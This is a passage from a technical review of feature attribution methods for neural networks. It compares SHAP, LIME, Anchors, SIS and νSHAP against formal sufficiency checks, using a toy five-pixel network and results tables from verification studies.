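| 0, 0.8, 1 (original) | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| −0.25, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −0.5, 1.2, 1 | 0.5 | +0.2 |
| 2.25, 0, 1 | 0 | −1 |

Each of the five pixels has the same score in all of the first three networks, so the scores can't be used to predict whether dimming pixel 3 lowers the margin, raises it or does nothing. In the last network, pixel 3 has a score of zero, although dimming it by the same amount has a larger effect than in any of the others.

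The theorem rules out certain inferences from SHAP scores, even though SHAP satisfies both completeness and linearity. This is narrower than Sarpong and Commey's summary, which says the theorem proves that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. The theorem is also a worst-case result over models. For any rule for drawing these inferences, there are networks on which the rule does no better than chance, but it may still work well on the networks people train.

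Attributions can still predict a feature's effect in some cases. In a linear model, the score and the reference together show the direction of the effect. The plain gradient, which does not satisfy completeness, correctly predicts the effect of sufficiently small changes. Knowing more about the model's structure can also help. Bilodeau and colleagues leave the case of conditional SHAP to future work. They recommend stating the question precisely and then evaluating the model directly on altered inputs, which can answer it better than an attribution does.

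Bilodeau and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of features, which brings it closer to sufficiency within ε. The theorem's assumptions exclude sufficiency over the full input range, because no background image lies outside that range. The toy network covers this case, since changing its constant changed its sufficient sets but not its scores.

### Later results on what scores reveal

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines how much an explanation narrows down the possible models for someone who already knows the prediction and the general type of model. It defines an explanation as informative if the set of models consistent with it is less able to fit random labels than the set consistent with the prediction alone. An explanation that rules out a few models is therefore not informative if the rest can still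 behave in almost any way.

By this standard, SHAP is not informative for decision trees of unlimited depth. The scores at an input depend only on the tree's average output and on its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with the input. A deep tree can put each point of a finite sample in a leaf so small that it contains none of the points that affect the scores, so the tree can fit any labels on the sample without changing them. This holds even for sums of deep single-feature trees, although SHAP correctly recovers each feature's contribution in those models.

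SHAP is informative for trees of limited depth once the sample is large enough. Gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, but become informative if they are bounded and cannot change too quickly. Günther and colleagues also suggest adding information to the explanation, such as a radius within which the gradient is guaranteed to change only slowly. Like sufficiency, this guarantee applies to every point in a region.

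Günther and colleagues make a similar distinction for anchors, which are rules describing a box of inputs that mostly get the same prediction. An anchor with exceptions is uninformative for trees of unlimited depth, but one without exceptions can be informative if its box has positive probability. This result doesn't carry over directly to sufficient explanations, because fixing real-valued pixels at exact values leaves a set of inputs with zero probability. We may therefore learn little about other images from the guarantee.

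Shapley values can support a guarantee if we compute them at enough inputs. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) study the common practice of averaging absolute SHAP scores over a dataset and dropping the features with the lowest averages. They construct a function on ring-shaped data that clearly depends on a feature whose marginal SHAP score is zero at every point of the ring. The score is zero because the calculation also evaluates the function outside the ring, where they chose its values to cancel the feature's effect.

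Their remedy is to compute scores for all combinations of feature values found in the data, even if those values never occur together. If a feature's score is zero at every such point, the function does not depend on that feature across these points. In practice, this means shuffling each column of the data independently before running KernelSHAP. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that, after this shuffling, dropping a feature with a small average score has little effect, however poorly KernelSHAP approximates the true Shapley values. But this guarantee concerns a feature's role across many inputs, so it does not follow from a zero for one image, such as the toy network's zero for pixel 5.

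*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) addresses a separate problem, instability when features are strongly correlated. It shows that no ranking of such features can be faithful to a single model, stable across retraining and complete all at once.

### In defence of attributions

Shapley values divide one prediction among the features relative to a chosen reference. They were not designed to certify that a set of pixels is enough to determine the prediction. Zero is the correct score for pixel 5 when the reference is black, but it doesn't mean that the pixel can be changed without affecting the prediction.

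Raskutti and colleagues make a similar point about feature importance in general, adding causal effects to the functional and statistical notions of relevance. They warn against using methods interchangeably, or benchmarking them against each other, unless the methods measure the same notion of importance. A top-ranked set's failure on a sufficiency check therefore doesn't show that the scores divide credit wrongly. But such failures matter to anyone who reads the set as sufficient, and Bassan and colleagues found that subsets from heuristic methods were insufficient in most cases. Another criticism is that Shapley values can give non-zero scores to features that are irrelevant in the formal sense.

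A worst-case check can also reject a set because of an image the network will never receive. The set {3, 5} fails only on images in which pixels 1 and 2 are nearly dark. If the camera never produces such images, the set works in practice, and holding another pixel fixed only makes the explanation longer. Baseline and marginal Shapley values also use unrealistic images, but they average over many images, whereas a single image can decide the result of a sufficiency check.

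Limiting changes to ε reduces this problem, and Bassan and colleagues consider the bounded version more feasible. Wu and colleagues suggest choosing ε so that counterexamples stay within the data distribution. This is difficult for images because even a small ε allows arbitrary patterns of pixel noise but rules out ordinary changes. For example, moving a stroke slightly to the left turns some pixels from black to white, which exceeds a small ε.

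Afzali, Della Corte and Papapantoleon (2026), in *Shapley-Based Structural Analysis of Neural Calibration for Stochastic Volatility Models*, study networks that infer a financial model's parameters from a grid of volatilities implied by option prices. Earlier work had used sensitivity-based attributions to highlight parts of the grid, but had not established whether those parts were enough to preserve the network's output. Afzali and colleagues combine SHAP with νSHAP, a variant based on the sufficiency of feature subsets. Both methods identified the same dominant regions, but their results differed for individual parameters, and the comparison revealed substantial redundancy in the grid. For one of the financial models, the researchers used νSHAP scores to greatly reduce the number of inputs and still matched the accuracy obtained with the full grid.

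## How often top-ranked pixels fail a formal check

The toy network proves that a set of top-ranked pixels can be insufficient, but a hand-built example cannot show how common this is. Researchers have therefore converted explanations of trained networks into sets of features and used a verifier to check whether each set is sufficient. Most of the sets fail, but only one of these experiments tests attributions. The others test methods that search for a sufficient set without proving that they have found one.

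### From a list of scores to a yes or no

A verifier can check a list of scores only after someone decides how many features to keep. One option is to keep every feature above a threshold, such as those with positive scores. Another is to keep as many features as a formal explanation of the same prediction contains. If the formal explanation of the toy input is {1, 5}, we keep the two top-ranked pixels. For Shapley values computed against a black baseline, these are {1, 2}, which fails the check because pixel 5 can light up.

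Matching the size stops an attribution from passing just by keeping most of the image. The rule is strict if the formal explanation is the smallest one, because a single unnecessary feature then makes the ranking fail. With the uniform background, for example, the top-ranked pixels may be {3, 5}, which is one pixel short of sufficient.

The result also depends on the perturbation region. All 32 subsets of the toy input's pixels are sufficient at ε = 0.3, compared with 29 at ε = 0.4 and 13 over the full range.

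A set of pixels can fail the check because the verifier finds a counterexample or because it stops without an answer. In the second case the set may still be sufficient, so the share of sets proved sufficient is only a lower bound on the share that are sufficient. Some researchers try random replacements for the pixels outside the set instead of using a verifier. This can overestimate the share, because a set can pass every replacement tried and still have a counterexample.

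### LIME, Anchors and SIS

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced the attribution method LIME in 2016. For an image, LIME usually switches off random selections of superpixels and records the network's output on each altered copy. It then fits a linear model to these outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original, and uses the coefficients as the superpixels' scores.

Anchors, which the same three researchers published in 2018, searches for a small set of features that keeps the prediction the same with high probability, such as 95%, when the other features vary at random. It estimates this probability by sampling. If we fill in the other toy pixels uniformly at random, pixel 5 alone meets the target, because the network still predicts A in 95.4% of cases. A verifier would reject {5} over the full range, because the margin can fall to −1.5.

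Sufficient input subsets (SIS), a method Carter and colleagues introduced in 2019, also returns a set of features. It masks features one at a time, each time choosing the one whose masking reduces the network's confidence least. Then it restores them in reverse order until the confidence passes a threshold. On the toy input, with black as the mask and a positive margin as the threshold, SIS returns either pixel 1 or pixel 2 alone. That pixel is enough for class A when the rest of the image is black, but not when pixel 5 is bright.

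### Attributions for two robot controllers

Formal checks of such explanations began in 2019. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva tested LIME, SHAP and Anchors on boosted trees trained on tabular data and found that many explanations were incorrect. That year, Narodytska and colleagues also studied Anchors on binarized neural networks. They translated the network and the explanation into a logical formula, then used a model counter to estimate how many of the inputs covered by the explanation got the same prediction.

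In *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023) tested LIME and SHAP on small networks that steer an agent step by step. In GridWorld, the agent moves on a 10 × 10 grid. Its network reads eight inputs (two pairs of coordinates and four obstacle sensors) and has two layers of 8 neurons. The network for TurtleBot, a robot navigation platform, reads nine inputs, seven of them from distance sensors, and has two layers of 32 neurons.

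An explanation here covers several consecutive steps and must guarantee the action at each one. The features outside the explanation have no ε bound and can take any values that respect the input limits and the rules connecting one step to the next.

The formal method finds the smallest explanation through contrastive examples, which are sets of features that can change the prediction when altered. The minimal contrastive examples for the toy input are {5}, {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 4}. A sufficient set must share at least one feature with each of them, because otherwise all the features in the missed example can vary, and the prediction can change.

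Bassan and colleagues used LIME and SHAP to select as many features as the smallest formal explanation contained, then checked whether each selection overlapped with every contrastive example. The table gives the percentage of selections that did.

| Controller | Method | 1 step | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridWorld | LIME | 15 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
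| GridWorld | SHAP | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurtleBot | LIME | 20 | 0 | 0 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 |
| TurtleBot | SHAP | 23 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even for a single decision, between 77% and 98% of the selections failed. Pass rates should fall somewhat with more steps, because one missed feature at any step invalidates the explanation of the whole run. If each step were an independent test, SHAP's 23% pass rate on TurtleBot would fall to about 5% for two steps and 1% for three, close to the actual results. The one-step column is therefore the best guide to how these attributions would do on an ordinary classifier.

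The low rates are also partly due to the strict size limit. The smallest explanation of one eight-step run in GridWorld contains only 5 of the run's 64 features, so a ranking passes only if its top five features form a correct explanation. A ranking fails whether it needs six features or sixty.

### Anchors and SIS on images

In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan and colleagues tested Anchors and SIS on 100 images each from MNIST, GTSRB and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. The MNIST network has seven hidden layers of 200 neurons, and the other two are small convolutional networks. The researchers set ε to 0.01 for MNIST and GTSRB and to 0.001 for CIFAR-10. The table shows the share of explanations that were sufficient and the average time per image.

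| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 25% (0.56 s) | 3% (1.17 s) | 17% (0.14 s) |
| SIS | 22% (323 s) | 0% (554 s) | 6% (95 s) |
| Verified explanation | 100% (122 s) | 100% (1,181 s) | 100% (10,235 s) |

The verified explanations pass the formal check by construction. Computing them on GTSRB took nearly three hours per image, while Anchors took a fraction of a second. On MNIST, however, SIS, which gives no proofs, took more than twice as long as the verified method, and most of its sets were insufficient.

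These results are for methods that select sets of features, so they are not failure rates for SHAP or gradient rankings. They show that a method that searches directly for a sufficient set can still fail to find one, even when the features outside the set can barely change. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.01 is about two and a half brightness steps in an 8-bit image, and 0.001 is about a quarter of a step.

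The test results depend partly on how robust the network is. Bassan and colleagues chose the smaller ε for CIFAR-10 because that network was not very robust. If tiny changes spread over many pixels can alter a prediction, a sufficient set must fix many of those pixels. If no change within ε can alter the prediction, every set passes, including the empty set and anything Anchors or SIS returns. A 25% success rate can therefore include images for which any explanation would have passed.

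When Bassan and colleagues raised ε from 0.007 to 0.012 on MNIST, the average verified explanation grew from 59 to 219 of the 784 pixels. Any set of pixels that is sufficient at one ε is also sufficient at every smaller ε, so reducing ε cannot lower the success rates of Anchors and SIS.

The verifier that Bassan and colleagues used, CORA, may also have missed some sufficient sets, because its bounds on the outputs can be too loose to prove sufficiency. The robot study doesn't have this problem, because each failure corresponds to an actual contrastive example.

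They also compared the explanations with annotations marking the traffic sign in each GTSRB image. About 93% of the pixels in their verified explanations were inside the annotated region, compared with 60% for Anchors. This comparison tests whether an explanation looks plausible to a person. If a network relies on the background, an accurate explanation should include it.

### Replacing the background

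Wu and colleagues used sampling to test Anchors explanations for 100 MNIST and 100 GTSRB images. They kept the pixels each explanation selected and replaced the rest of the image with the corresponding parts of other images from the same dataset. An explanation passed if the prediction never changed.

| Replacements tried per explanation | 10 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST explanations that survived | 85 | 52 | 40 | 37 |
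| GTSRB explanations that survived | 72 | 23 | 16 | 15 |

In one case, replacing the background of a "keep right" sign made the network predict "yield" with 99.92% confidence. The sample may have missed counterexamples for the 37 and 15 remaining sets, so these numbers are upper bounds on how many sets are sufficient against arbitrary backgrounds.

A tight size limit did not cause the failures. The Anchors explanations kept more than half of the pixels on average, 495 of 784 on MNIST and 558 of 1,024 on GTSRB.

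Anchors did fairly well on MNIST by its own standard. A pixel set that preserves the prediction for exactly 95% of backgrounds has a 60% chance of passing a test with 10 random background replacements and a 0.6% chance of passing one with 100. On MNIST, 85% of sets passed with 10 replacements and 52% passed with 100, so many of them must preserve the prediction for far more than 95% of these backgrounds. Almost all sets that only just meet a 95% target would fail a test with 1,000 replacements.

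In the same table, Wu and colleagues report 100% robustness for their own verified explanations, but they proved this only for changes of at most 5% per pixel on MNIST and 0.5% on GTSRB, while the Anchors explanations were tested against completely new backgrounds. Even the empty set is a verified explanation for the toy input at ε = 0.3, although replacing the whole image can change the prediction. Wu and colleagues left LIME out of the test because robustness is not its main goal.

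### Comparisons from 2026

Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) tested verified explanations against new backgrounds in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*. They used 100 correctly classified images per dataset and adapted LIME and Anchors to look for small sets of pixels that keep the prediction stable with high probability. For each explanation, they replaced the other pixels 500 times with pixels from images of one wrong class, the target. The score is the share of trials in which the network did not switch to the target class.

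| Method | MNIST: score | MNIST: pixels kept | GTSRB: score | GTSRB: pixels kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME (adapted) | 0.93 | 44 | 0.60 | 47 |
| Anchors (adapted) | 0.94 | 42 | 0.56 | 75 |
| VeriX | 0.99 | 472 | 0.93 | 765 |
| ViTaX | 0.97 | 121 | 0.70 | 31 |

VeriX, Wu and colleagues' method, scores highest here, but it also keeps the most pixels, which leaves less of the image to replace.

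These scores are much higher than the success rates above because the test is more lenient. It averages over trials, whereas a sufficient set must keep the prediction in all of them. If a set keeps the prediction in 94% of random trials, its chance of doing so 500 times in a row is practically zero, so the average score can be 0.94 even if none of the explanations is sufficient. The test also counts a switch to any class other than the target as a success.

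Wang and colleagues' ViTaX selects pixels to which the target class is highly sensitive and proves that changing those pixels by up to ε will not make the network prefer the target class. The background test instead fixes the selected pixels and changes all the others. On GTSRB, ViTaX explanations failed 30% of these trials, so a formal guarantee for one kind of change need not carry over to another.

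In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of replacing a verifier with sampling. A neural additive model passes each input feature through its own small network and adds up the results. It is easier to analyse than an ordinary network because the worst case for each feature doesn't depend on the others. The researchers ran their algorithm for finding the smallest sufficient explanation twice, once with a verifier and once with 1,000 evenly spaced samples in place of each verification query. They then used α,β-CROWN to check the explanations found by sampling.

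Only 31% of the feature sets found by sampling were verifiably sufficient on CREDIT and 25% on FICO HELOC, two tabular datasets. Sampling took 5 to 7 seconds per explanation, compared with 133 and 318 seconds for the verified version. Its sets were also smaller, averaging 2.7 and 3.0 features instead of 3.8 and 5.6, because the samples missed some of the lowest outputs, which made features look safe to drop. The algorithm removes as many features as it can, so it tends to stop when the margin is nearly zero, where even a small error can leave the set insufficient.

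This experiment isolates the effect of sampling, since both versions use the same models and the same search, although it doesn't involve attributions either. The explanations failed even though each component network has only one input and 1,000 samples cover its range quite densely. No practical number of samples could cover the possible backgrounds of an image this well.

### Deletion and insertion curves

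Researchers usually evaluate attributions without proofs. A common test, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko proposed in 2018, uses two curves. For the deletion curve, we replace pixels with a fixed value such as black, starting with the highest-ranked, and record the network's output after each step. A good ranking should make the output fall quickly. For the insertion curve, we start from a black or blurred image and restore the original pixels in the same order, so a good ranking should make the output rise quickly. The area under each curve summarises the result.

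The curves take little compute, since each needs only one run of the network per step, and they don't require choosing a single k. But they can give a better score to the wrong ranking for someone who wants a sufficient set. The table compares two orders of the toy pixels, with black as the replacement value. It shows the average margin over the six images at each step of the curves, from no pixels changed to all five.

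| Order of pixels | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Top-k sets that are sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.67 | 1.83 | only k = 5 |
| 5, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.50 | 1.00 | k = 2, 3, 4 and 5 |

The first order is the Shapley ranking with black as the baseline, and no other order has a lower deletion average. It scores better than the second order on both curves, but its top-ranked pixels are sufficient over the full range only when they include the whole image. The first two pixels of the second order are sufficient. The second order scores worse because it starts with pixel 5, which is already black, so deleting or restoring it has no effect. With white as the replacement value, the second order scores better on both curves.

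Whatever the replacement value, the insertion curve tests the top k pixels with only one version of the complement for each k. If the predicted class differs from the original, the top k pixels are not sufficient over the full range, but if it is the same, we know only that this version of the complement doesn't change it. For an MNIST digit, the curve covers 785 images, while a sufficient explanation has to hold for every setting of the complement. When ε is small, a black or blurred background usually lies outside the perturbation region, so a change of class on the curve doesn't refute sufficiency within ε.

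The deletion curve is a less direct test of whether the top-ranked pixels are sufficient, because it changes those pixels and keeps the others. If the prediction changes after k deletions, the remaining pixels are not sufficient. This is evidence that the top-ranked pixels matter, but the top k may still be insufficient on their own.

### What the failure rates leave open

Like SHAP, the other methods were not designed to guarantee sufficiency. LIME describes how the network behaves on average near an input, Anchors looks for features that preserve the prediction with high probability, and SIS tests only one way of masking the remaining features. Readers are most likely to mistake the output of Anchors or SIS for a guarantee, because both return a set of features described as enough for the prediction.

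The published tables also don't report how often a random set of the same size would pass. Without that comparison, it is hard to judge how much information about sufficiency a pass rate of 15% or 23% reflects. For the toy input, a random pair of pixels is sufficient over the full range 20% of the time, while the top-ranked pair against black always fails.

All the networks are small by current standards because verification is slow. The controllers in the robot study have at most 64 hidden neurons, and the image networks classify pictures of at most 32 by 32 pixels. Failure rates could be higher for large classifiers, since larger images have more pixels that can change together. They could also be lower if training has made the network robust within the chosen ε.

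The largest gap in this work is that no study used a verifier to check whether the top-ranked pixels of a SHAP or gradient map were sufficient. The failure rate for those rankings on images therefore remains unmeasured here. The robot study formally checked SHAP and LIME, but its features were coordinates and sensor readings. The image studies either checked Anchors and SIS with a verifier or tested explanations on sampled backgrounds.

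## The dispute over Shapley scores for irrelevant features

A set of top-ranked features that fails a sufficiency check leaves out something the prediction depends on. Some critics of SHAP go further and object to the scores of single features. They point out that a feature can have a non-zero Shapley value even if it is irrelevant, meaning that no minimal sufficient explanation contains it, and that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of zero.

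Both happen in the toy network if we darken pixel 4, which makes the input (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) and the margin 2.5. If pixels 1 and 2 can both vary, the margin can fall to −0.5 even with the other three fixed, so an explanation must include pixel 1 or pixel 2. The only minimal explanations over the full range are {1, 5} and {2, 5}, so pixels 3 and 4 are irrelevant. Against a black baseline, the Shapley values are (1.5, 1.5, 1, 0, 0). Pixel 3 scores 1 although it is irrelevant, and pixel 5 scores 0 although it is in both explanations. With the uniform background, pixel 5 scores 2.5, but pixel 3 still scores 0.5, the same as pixels 1 and 2.

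### A search through the Boolean functions

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, originally wanted to know how closely the SHAP software approximates exact Shapley values. They used six classifiers small enough for exact computation, and SHAP ranked the features in the same order as the exact values for only 3.5% of 3,200 inputs. The exact values also disagreed with the minimal sufficient explanations.

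To find out how often this happens, they checked all 65,536 functions that take four binary features and return 0 or 1, at all 16 inputs of each function. They defined the value of a set of features as the function's average output when those features are fixed at their input values and the others are uniformly random.

| Failure | Functions with at least one such input | Cases found |
|---|---|---|
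| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% | 781,696 |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% | 105,184 |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.90% | 43,008 |
| The first and third failures occur together | 3.96% | 5,728 |

The percentages overstate the risk for a single prediction, because a function counts as soon as one of its 16 inputs shows the failure. There are 1,048,576 pairs of a function and an input. An irrelevant feature therefore outranks a relevant one in at most 10% of them, and a relevant feature scores zero in at most 4%. (The ranking here uses absolute values.)

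Most of these functions are also arbitrary patterns of zeros and ones that no one would train a model to compute. The six classifiers are a better guide to practice, since Huang and Marques-Silva derived them from decision trees trained on standard datasets with 6 to 10 binary features. Depending on the classifier, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for 3% to 59% of the inputs, and the share was more than half in three of the six. In one of those three classifiers, at least two of the three top-ranked features were irrelevant for about a quarter of the inputs. No relevant feature scored exactly zero in any of the six, so that failure may be rare in trained models.

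A search through small functions doesn't show whether the problem disappears with more features. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) proved in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* that functions with these failures exist for any number of features beyond two or three. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) adds that for any number of features from four up, there is a Boolean function for which an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute score. These proofs show that such functions exist, but not how common the failures are in large models.

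### An example with two features

The smallest example has two binary features and three possible outputs:

- 1 if x1 = 1
- 4 if x1 = 0 and x2 = 0
- 0 if x1 = 0 and x2 = 1

The input is (1, 1), so the output is 1. Fixing x1 keeps the output at 1 for any value of x2, but if only x2 is fixed, changing x1 makes the output 0. The only minimal explanation is therefore {1}, so x2 is irrelevant.

With all four inputs equally likely, the values of the sets are

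- v(∅) = (1 + 1 + 4 + 0)/4 = 1.5
- v({1}) = 1
- v({2}) = (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5
- v({1, 2}) = 1

If x1 is added first, it lowers the average from 1.5 to 1. If it is added second, it raises the average from 0.5 to 1. The two changes cancel, so x1 scores 0, even though it is the only feature that matters for keeping the prediction. Feature x2 lowers the average by 1 if it is added first and changes nothing if it is added second, so it scores −0.5.

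The result depends on the outputs at x1 = 0, where the prediction has already changed. Replacing the 4 with a 2 changes the scores to 0.25 and −0.25, although the minimal explanation is the same. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) give a family of such models where the output is 1 − 6α at (0, 0) and 1 + 2α at (0, 1). For every non-zero α, x1 scores 0 and x2 scores α. The example above has α = −1/2, and increasing α can make the irrelevant feature's score arbitrarily large. Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem also relies on being able to change a model's behaviour far from the input.

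If the three outputs are class names, averaging them makes no sense. One remedy is to score 1 if the model keeps its prediction and 0 if it doesn't. The value of a set of features is then the probability that the prediction stays the same when the other features are random while the set's features are fixed. This gives v(∅) = 0.5, v({1}) = 1, v({2}) = 0.5 and v({1, 2}) = 1, so x1 scores 0.5 and x2 scores 0, as we would want.

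### Boolean cases that the remedy leaves unchanged

The remedy does not help with functions that already return 0 or 1. If the prediction is 1, "prediction kept" equals the output. If the prediction is 0, it equals 1 minus the output, which only reverses the sign of every score. All the counts in the table above are therefore unchanged.

One of Huang and Marques-Silva's cases has four binary features and the input (0, 0, 0, 1). The function returns 1 whenever x1 = 1. When x1 = 0, it returns 0 if exactly one of the other three features differs from its value in the input, and 1 otherwise. The prediction for the input is therefore 1. Fixing features 2, 3 and 4 at their input values guarantees this prediction, but if any of them can vary, changing it alone while x1 = 0 turns the output to 0. So {2, 3, 4} is the only minimal explanation, and x1 is irrelevant.

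Revealing that x1 = 0 nevertheless makes an output of 1 less likely. The probability falls by 3/16 if none of the other features is known, by 1/4 if one or two are known, and by 0 if all three are. These four cases are equally likely in a random order, so x1 scores −(3/16 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 0)/4 ≈ −0.172. The three relevant features score about 0.120 each, so the irrelevant feature ranks first by absolute value.

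A relevant feature can also score zero in a Boolean function. In another of their examples, x1 acts as a switch: the output is x2 if x1 = 1 and x3 if x1 = 0. At (1, 1, 1) the minimal explanations are {1, 2} and {2, 3}, so x1 is relevant. Revealing x1 when only x2 is known raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1. Revealing it when only x3 is known lowers the expected output from 3/4 to 1/2. These changes cancel, and revealing x1 has no effect in all other situations, so its score is 0.

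### Models with continuous outputs

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, collect counterexamples for other kinds of model. These matter because most neural networks take real-valued inputs and compute continuous functions, so a defender of SHAP might dismiss the earlier cases as products of discrete logic. For regression, a prediction counts as unchanged if the output moves by no more than a tolerance δ.

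One of their models has two features, x1 and x2, each between −0.5 and 1.5. It returns x1 if x1 is at least 0.5. Otherwise it returns x2 + 1 if x2 is at least 0.5, and x2 − 2 if not. At (1, 1) the output is 1, and fixing x1 at 1 keeps it at 1 whatever the value of x2. The set values are 0.5 for the empty set, 1 for {1}, 1.5 for {2} and 1 for both features, so x1 gets a Shapley score of 0 and x2 gets 0.5. This model is discontinuous, but Létoffé and colleagues also give one whose output changes at a bounded rate, and x1 scores 0 there as well. They report that the failures also occur in differentiable models.

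### Contribution and sufficiency

One reply is that contribution and sufficiency are different properties, so a mismatch between them is not a fault.

The critics address this objection in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023). They argue that the mismatch is too extreme to excuse, because a feature decisive for the prediction can score zero, while one that plays no part in any explanation or adversarial example can have the largest absolute score. They also judge SHAP by a standard its supporters set. In 2010, Štrumbelj and Kononenko justified Shapley values partly on the ground that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of zero.

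That justification holds if "influence" means changing the value of some set, as in the null player axiom. The irrelevant features above do have influence in that sense. In the four-feature case, x1 = 0 allows the prediction to be overturned, whereas x1 = 1 would have guaranteed it. The negative score of x1 correctly reflects evidence against the prediction, and sorting by signed value would put x1 last. Toy pixel 4 is similar because it is dark, which is its worst value for class A. Toy pixel 3 raises the margin, but by too little to complete any explanation that doesn't already work without it.

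Zero scores for relevant features are harder to defend than non-zero scores for irrelevant ones, which are mostly a problem of interpretation. The null player axiom gives a score of zero to any feature that contributes nothing to any coalition, but a feature can also score zero because strong positive and negative effects cancel. In the two-feature example, the effects are −0.5 and +0.5, so a user who reads the zero as "no influence" would be wrong even about the feature's contribution.

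Few independent defences seem to address the counterexamples themselves. Létoffé and colleagues quote one group of SHAP users who acknowledge its limitations but point to its demonstrated effectiveness, its role in discoveries published in leading journals, and more than 34,000 citations. Others suggest having domain experts check the scores. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity doesn't establish rigour and that expert checks are error-prone for complex models. They want the most important conclusions drawn with SHAP reassessed. That is reasonable for studies that used the scores to decide which features a model needs, but the counterexamples don't undermine studies that used them only to find what moved an output away from its average.

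*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), a later paper by the critics, traces the failures to the value functions in earlier use, not to Shapley's formula, and lists properties that a better value function should have. One is that a feature scores zero if and only if it is irrelevant. Another is that renaming the classes, or changing the numbers assigned to them, must not change the scores, which rules out what happened when we replaced the 4 with a 2.

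### Scores based on sufficiency

Marques-Silva and colleagues use a value function with these properties:

v(S) = 1 if S is a sufficient explanation, and 0 otherwise.

They call the resulting Shapley values νSHAP. Shapley and Martin Shubik used the same kind of value function in 1954 to measure voting power, where a coalition either has enough votes to win or doesn't. If we add features one at a time in a random order, the set eventually becomes sufficient and stays sufficient. Unless the empty set is already sufficient, exactly one feature makes the set sufficient, and a feature's νSHAP score is the probability that it is the one that does.

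In the toy network with the original input (1, 1, 1, 1, 0), pixel 5 completes a sufficient set if pixel 1, pixel 2, or both of pixels 3 and 4 have arrived before it. That never happens if pixel 5 comes first. It happens half the time if pixel 5 comes second and always if it comes later, so the score is (0 + 1/2 + 1 + 1 + 1)/5 = 0.7. Pixel 1 completes the set only if {5}, {3, 5} or {4, 5} came before it, with total weight 1/20 + 1/30 + 1/30 ≈ 0.117. Pixel 3 does so only after {4, 5}, with weight 1/30. The scores are

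(0.117, 0.117, 0.033, 0.033, 0.70)

and they add up to 1. If pixel 4 is dark, they are (0.167, 0.167, 0, 0, 0.667), so both irrelevant pixels score exactly zero.

If a set of features has value 1 when it is sufficient and 0 otherwise, irrelevant features always score zero and relevant features always score above zero. Adding an irrelevant feature never makes an insufficient set sufficient, because any minimal explanation in the new set was already in the old one. A relevant feature belongs to at least one minimal explanation and contributes 1 when added to the other features in that explanation. Its score is therefore positive, because no contribution is negative.

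Unlike ordinary Shapley values, exact νSHAP scores therefore guarantee that all the features scoring zero can vary at once without changing the prediction. This is because the features with positive scores include every minimal explanation, so together they are sufficient for the prediction.

A high rank alone still guarantees little. With the constant in the toy network's score for B raised to 3.2, as before, every minimal explanation contains pixel 5, one of pixels 1 and 2, and one of pixels 3 and 4. Pixel 5 scores 0.533 and the other four tie at 0.117, so the top three could be {1, 2, 5}, which is not sufficient. A single score per pixel can't show whether two pixels are interchangeable or complementary.

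νSHAP also gives up information. Its scores have no sign, so they can't show that a pixel counts against the prediction, and they don't measure how far a pixel moves the margin. A set that fails on one random fill in 216, like {3, 5} in the original toy network, is worth 0, the same as a set that fails on half of them.

The scores also depend on the perturbation region. At ε = 0.4, the minimal explanations of the original toy input are {1}, {2}, {5} and {3, 4}, and the scores become (0.3, 0.3, 0.05, 0.05, 0.3). Pixel 5, which had clearly ranked first, now ties with pixels 1 and 2. At ε = 0.3, the empty set is sufficient, and every pixel scores zero.

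### The cost of checking sufficiency

In 2023, Huang and Marques-Silva doubted that a better value function would be practical. For one class of logical circuits, exact Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time, but deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete. Computing scores that are zero exactly for irrelevant features would also decide relevance, so no polynomial-time algorithm can compute them for those circuits unless P = NP. Later, *Towards trustable SHAP scores* found that the new value functions are at least as hard to compute as the old ones, and Létoffé and colleagues know of no polynomial-time algorithm for the corrected scores.

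Marques-Silva and colleagues therefore estimate νSHAP by sampling feature orders. They allow an error of 0.0015 with 98.5% confidence, which requires up to about 660,000 orders by the usual formula for sampling error. Because a sufficient set of features stays sufficient when more are added, a binary search can find the decisive pixel of a 784-pixel image with about ten verifier calls per order, but explaining one digit can still take more than six million calls.

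To avoid these calls, their software, nuSHAP, tests sufficiency on a finite sample of inputs. A set of features passes if every input in the sample that matches the original on those features gets the same prediction. This is fast because it only requires looking through a table, and it needs no access to the network's weights. But the guarantee covers only the sample, so a feature that is relevant to the network may score zero because the sample contains no input that shows why it is needed.

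### Counting minimal explanations

In 2023, Huang and Marques-Silva suggested another way to respect relevance. Their method lists all the minimal explanations and scores each feature by how often it occurs in them, giving more weight to smaller explanations. Irrelevant features occur in no minimal explanation, so they score zero.

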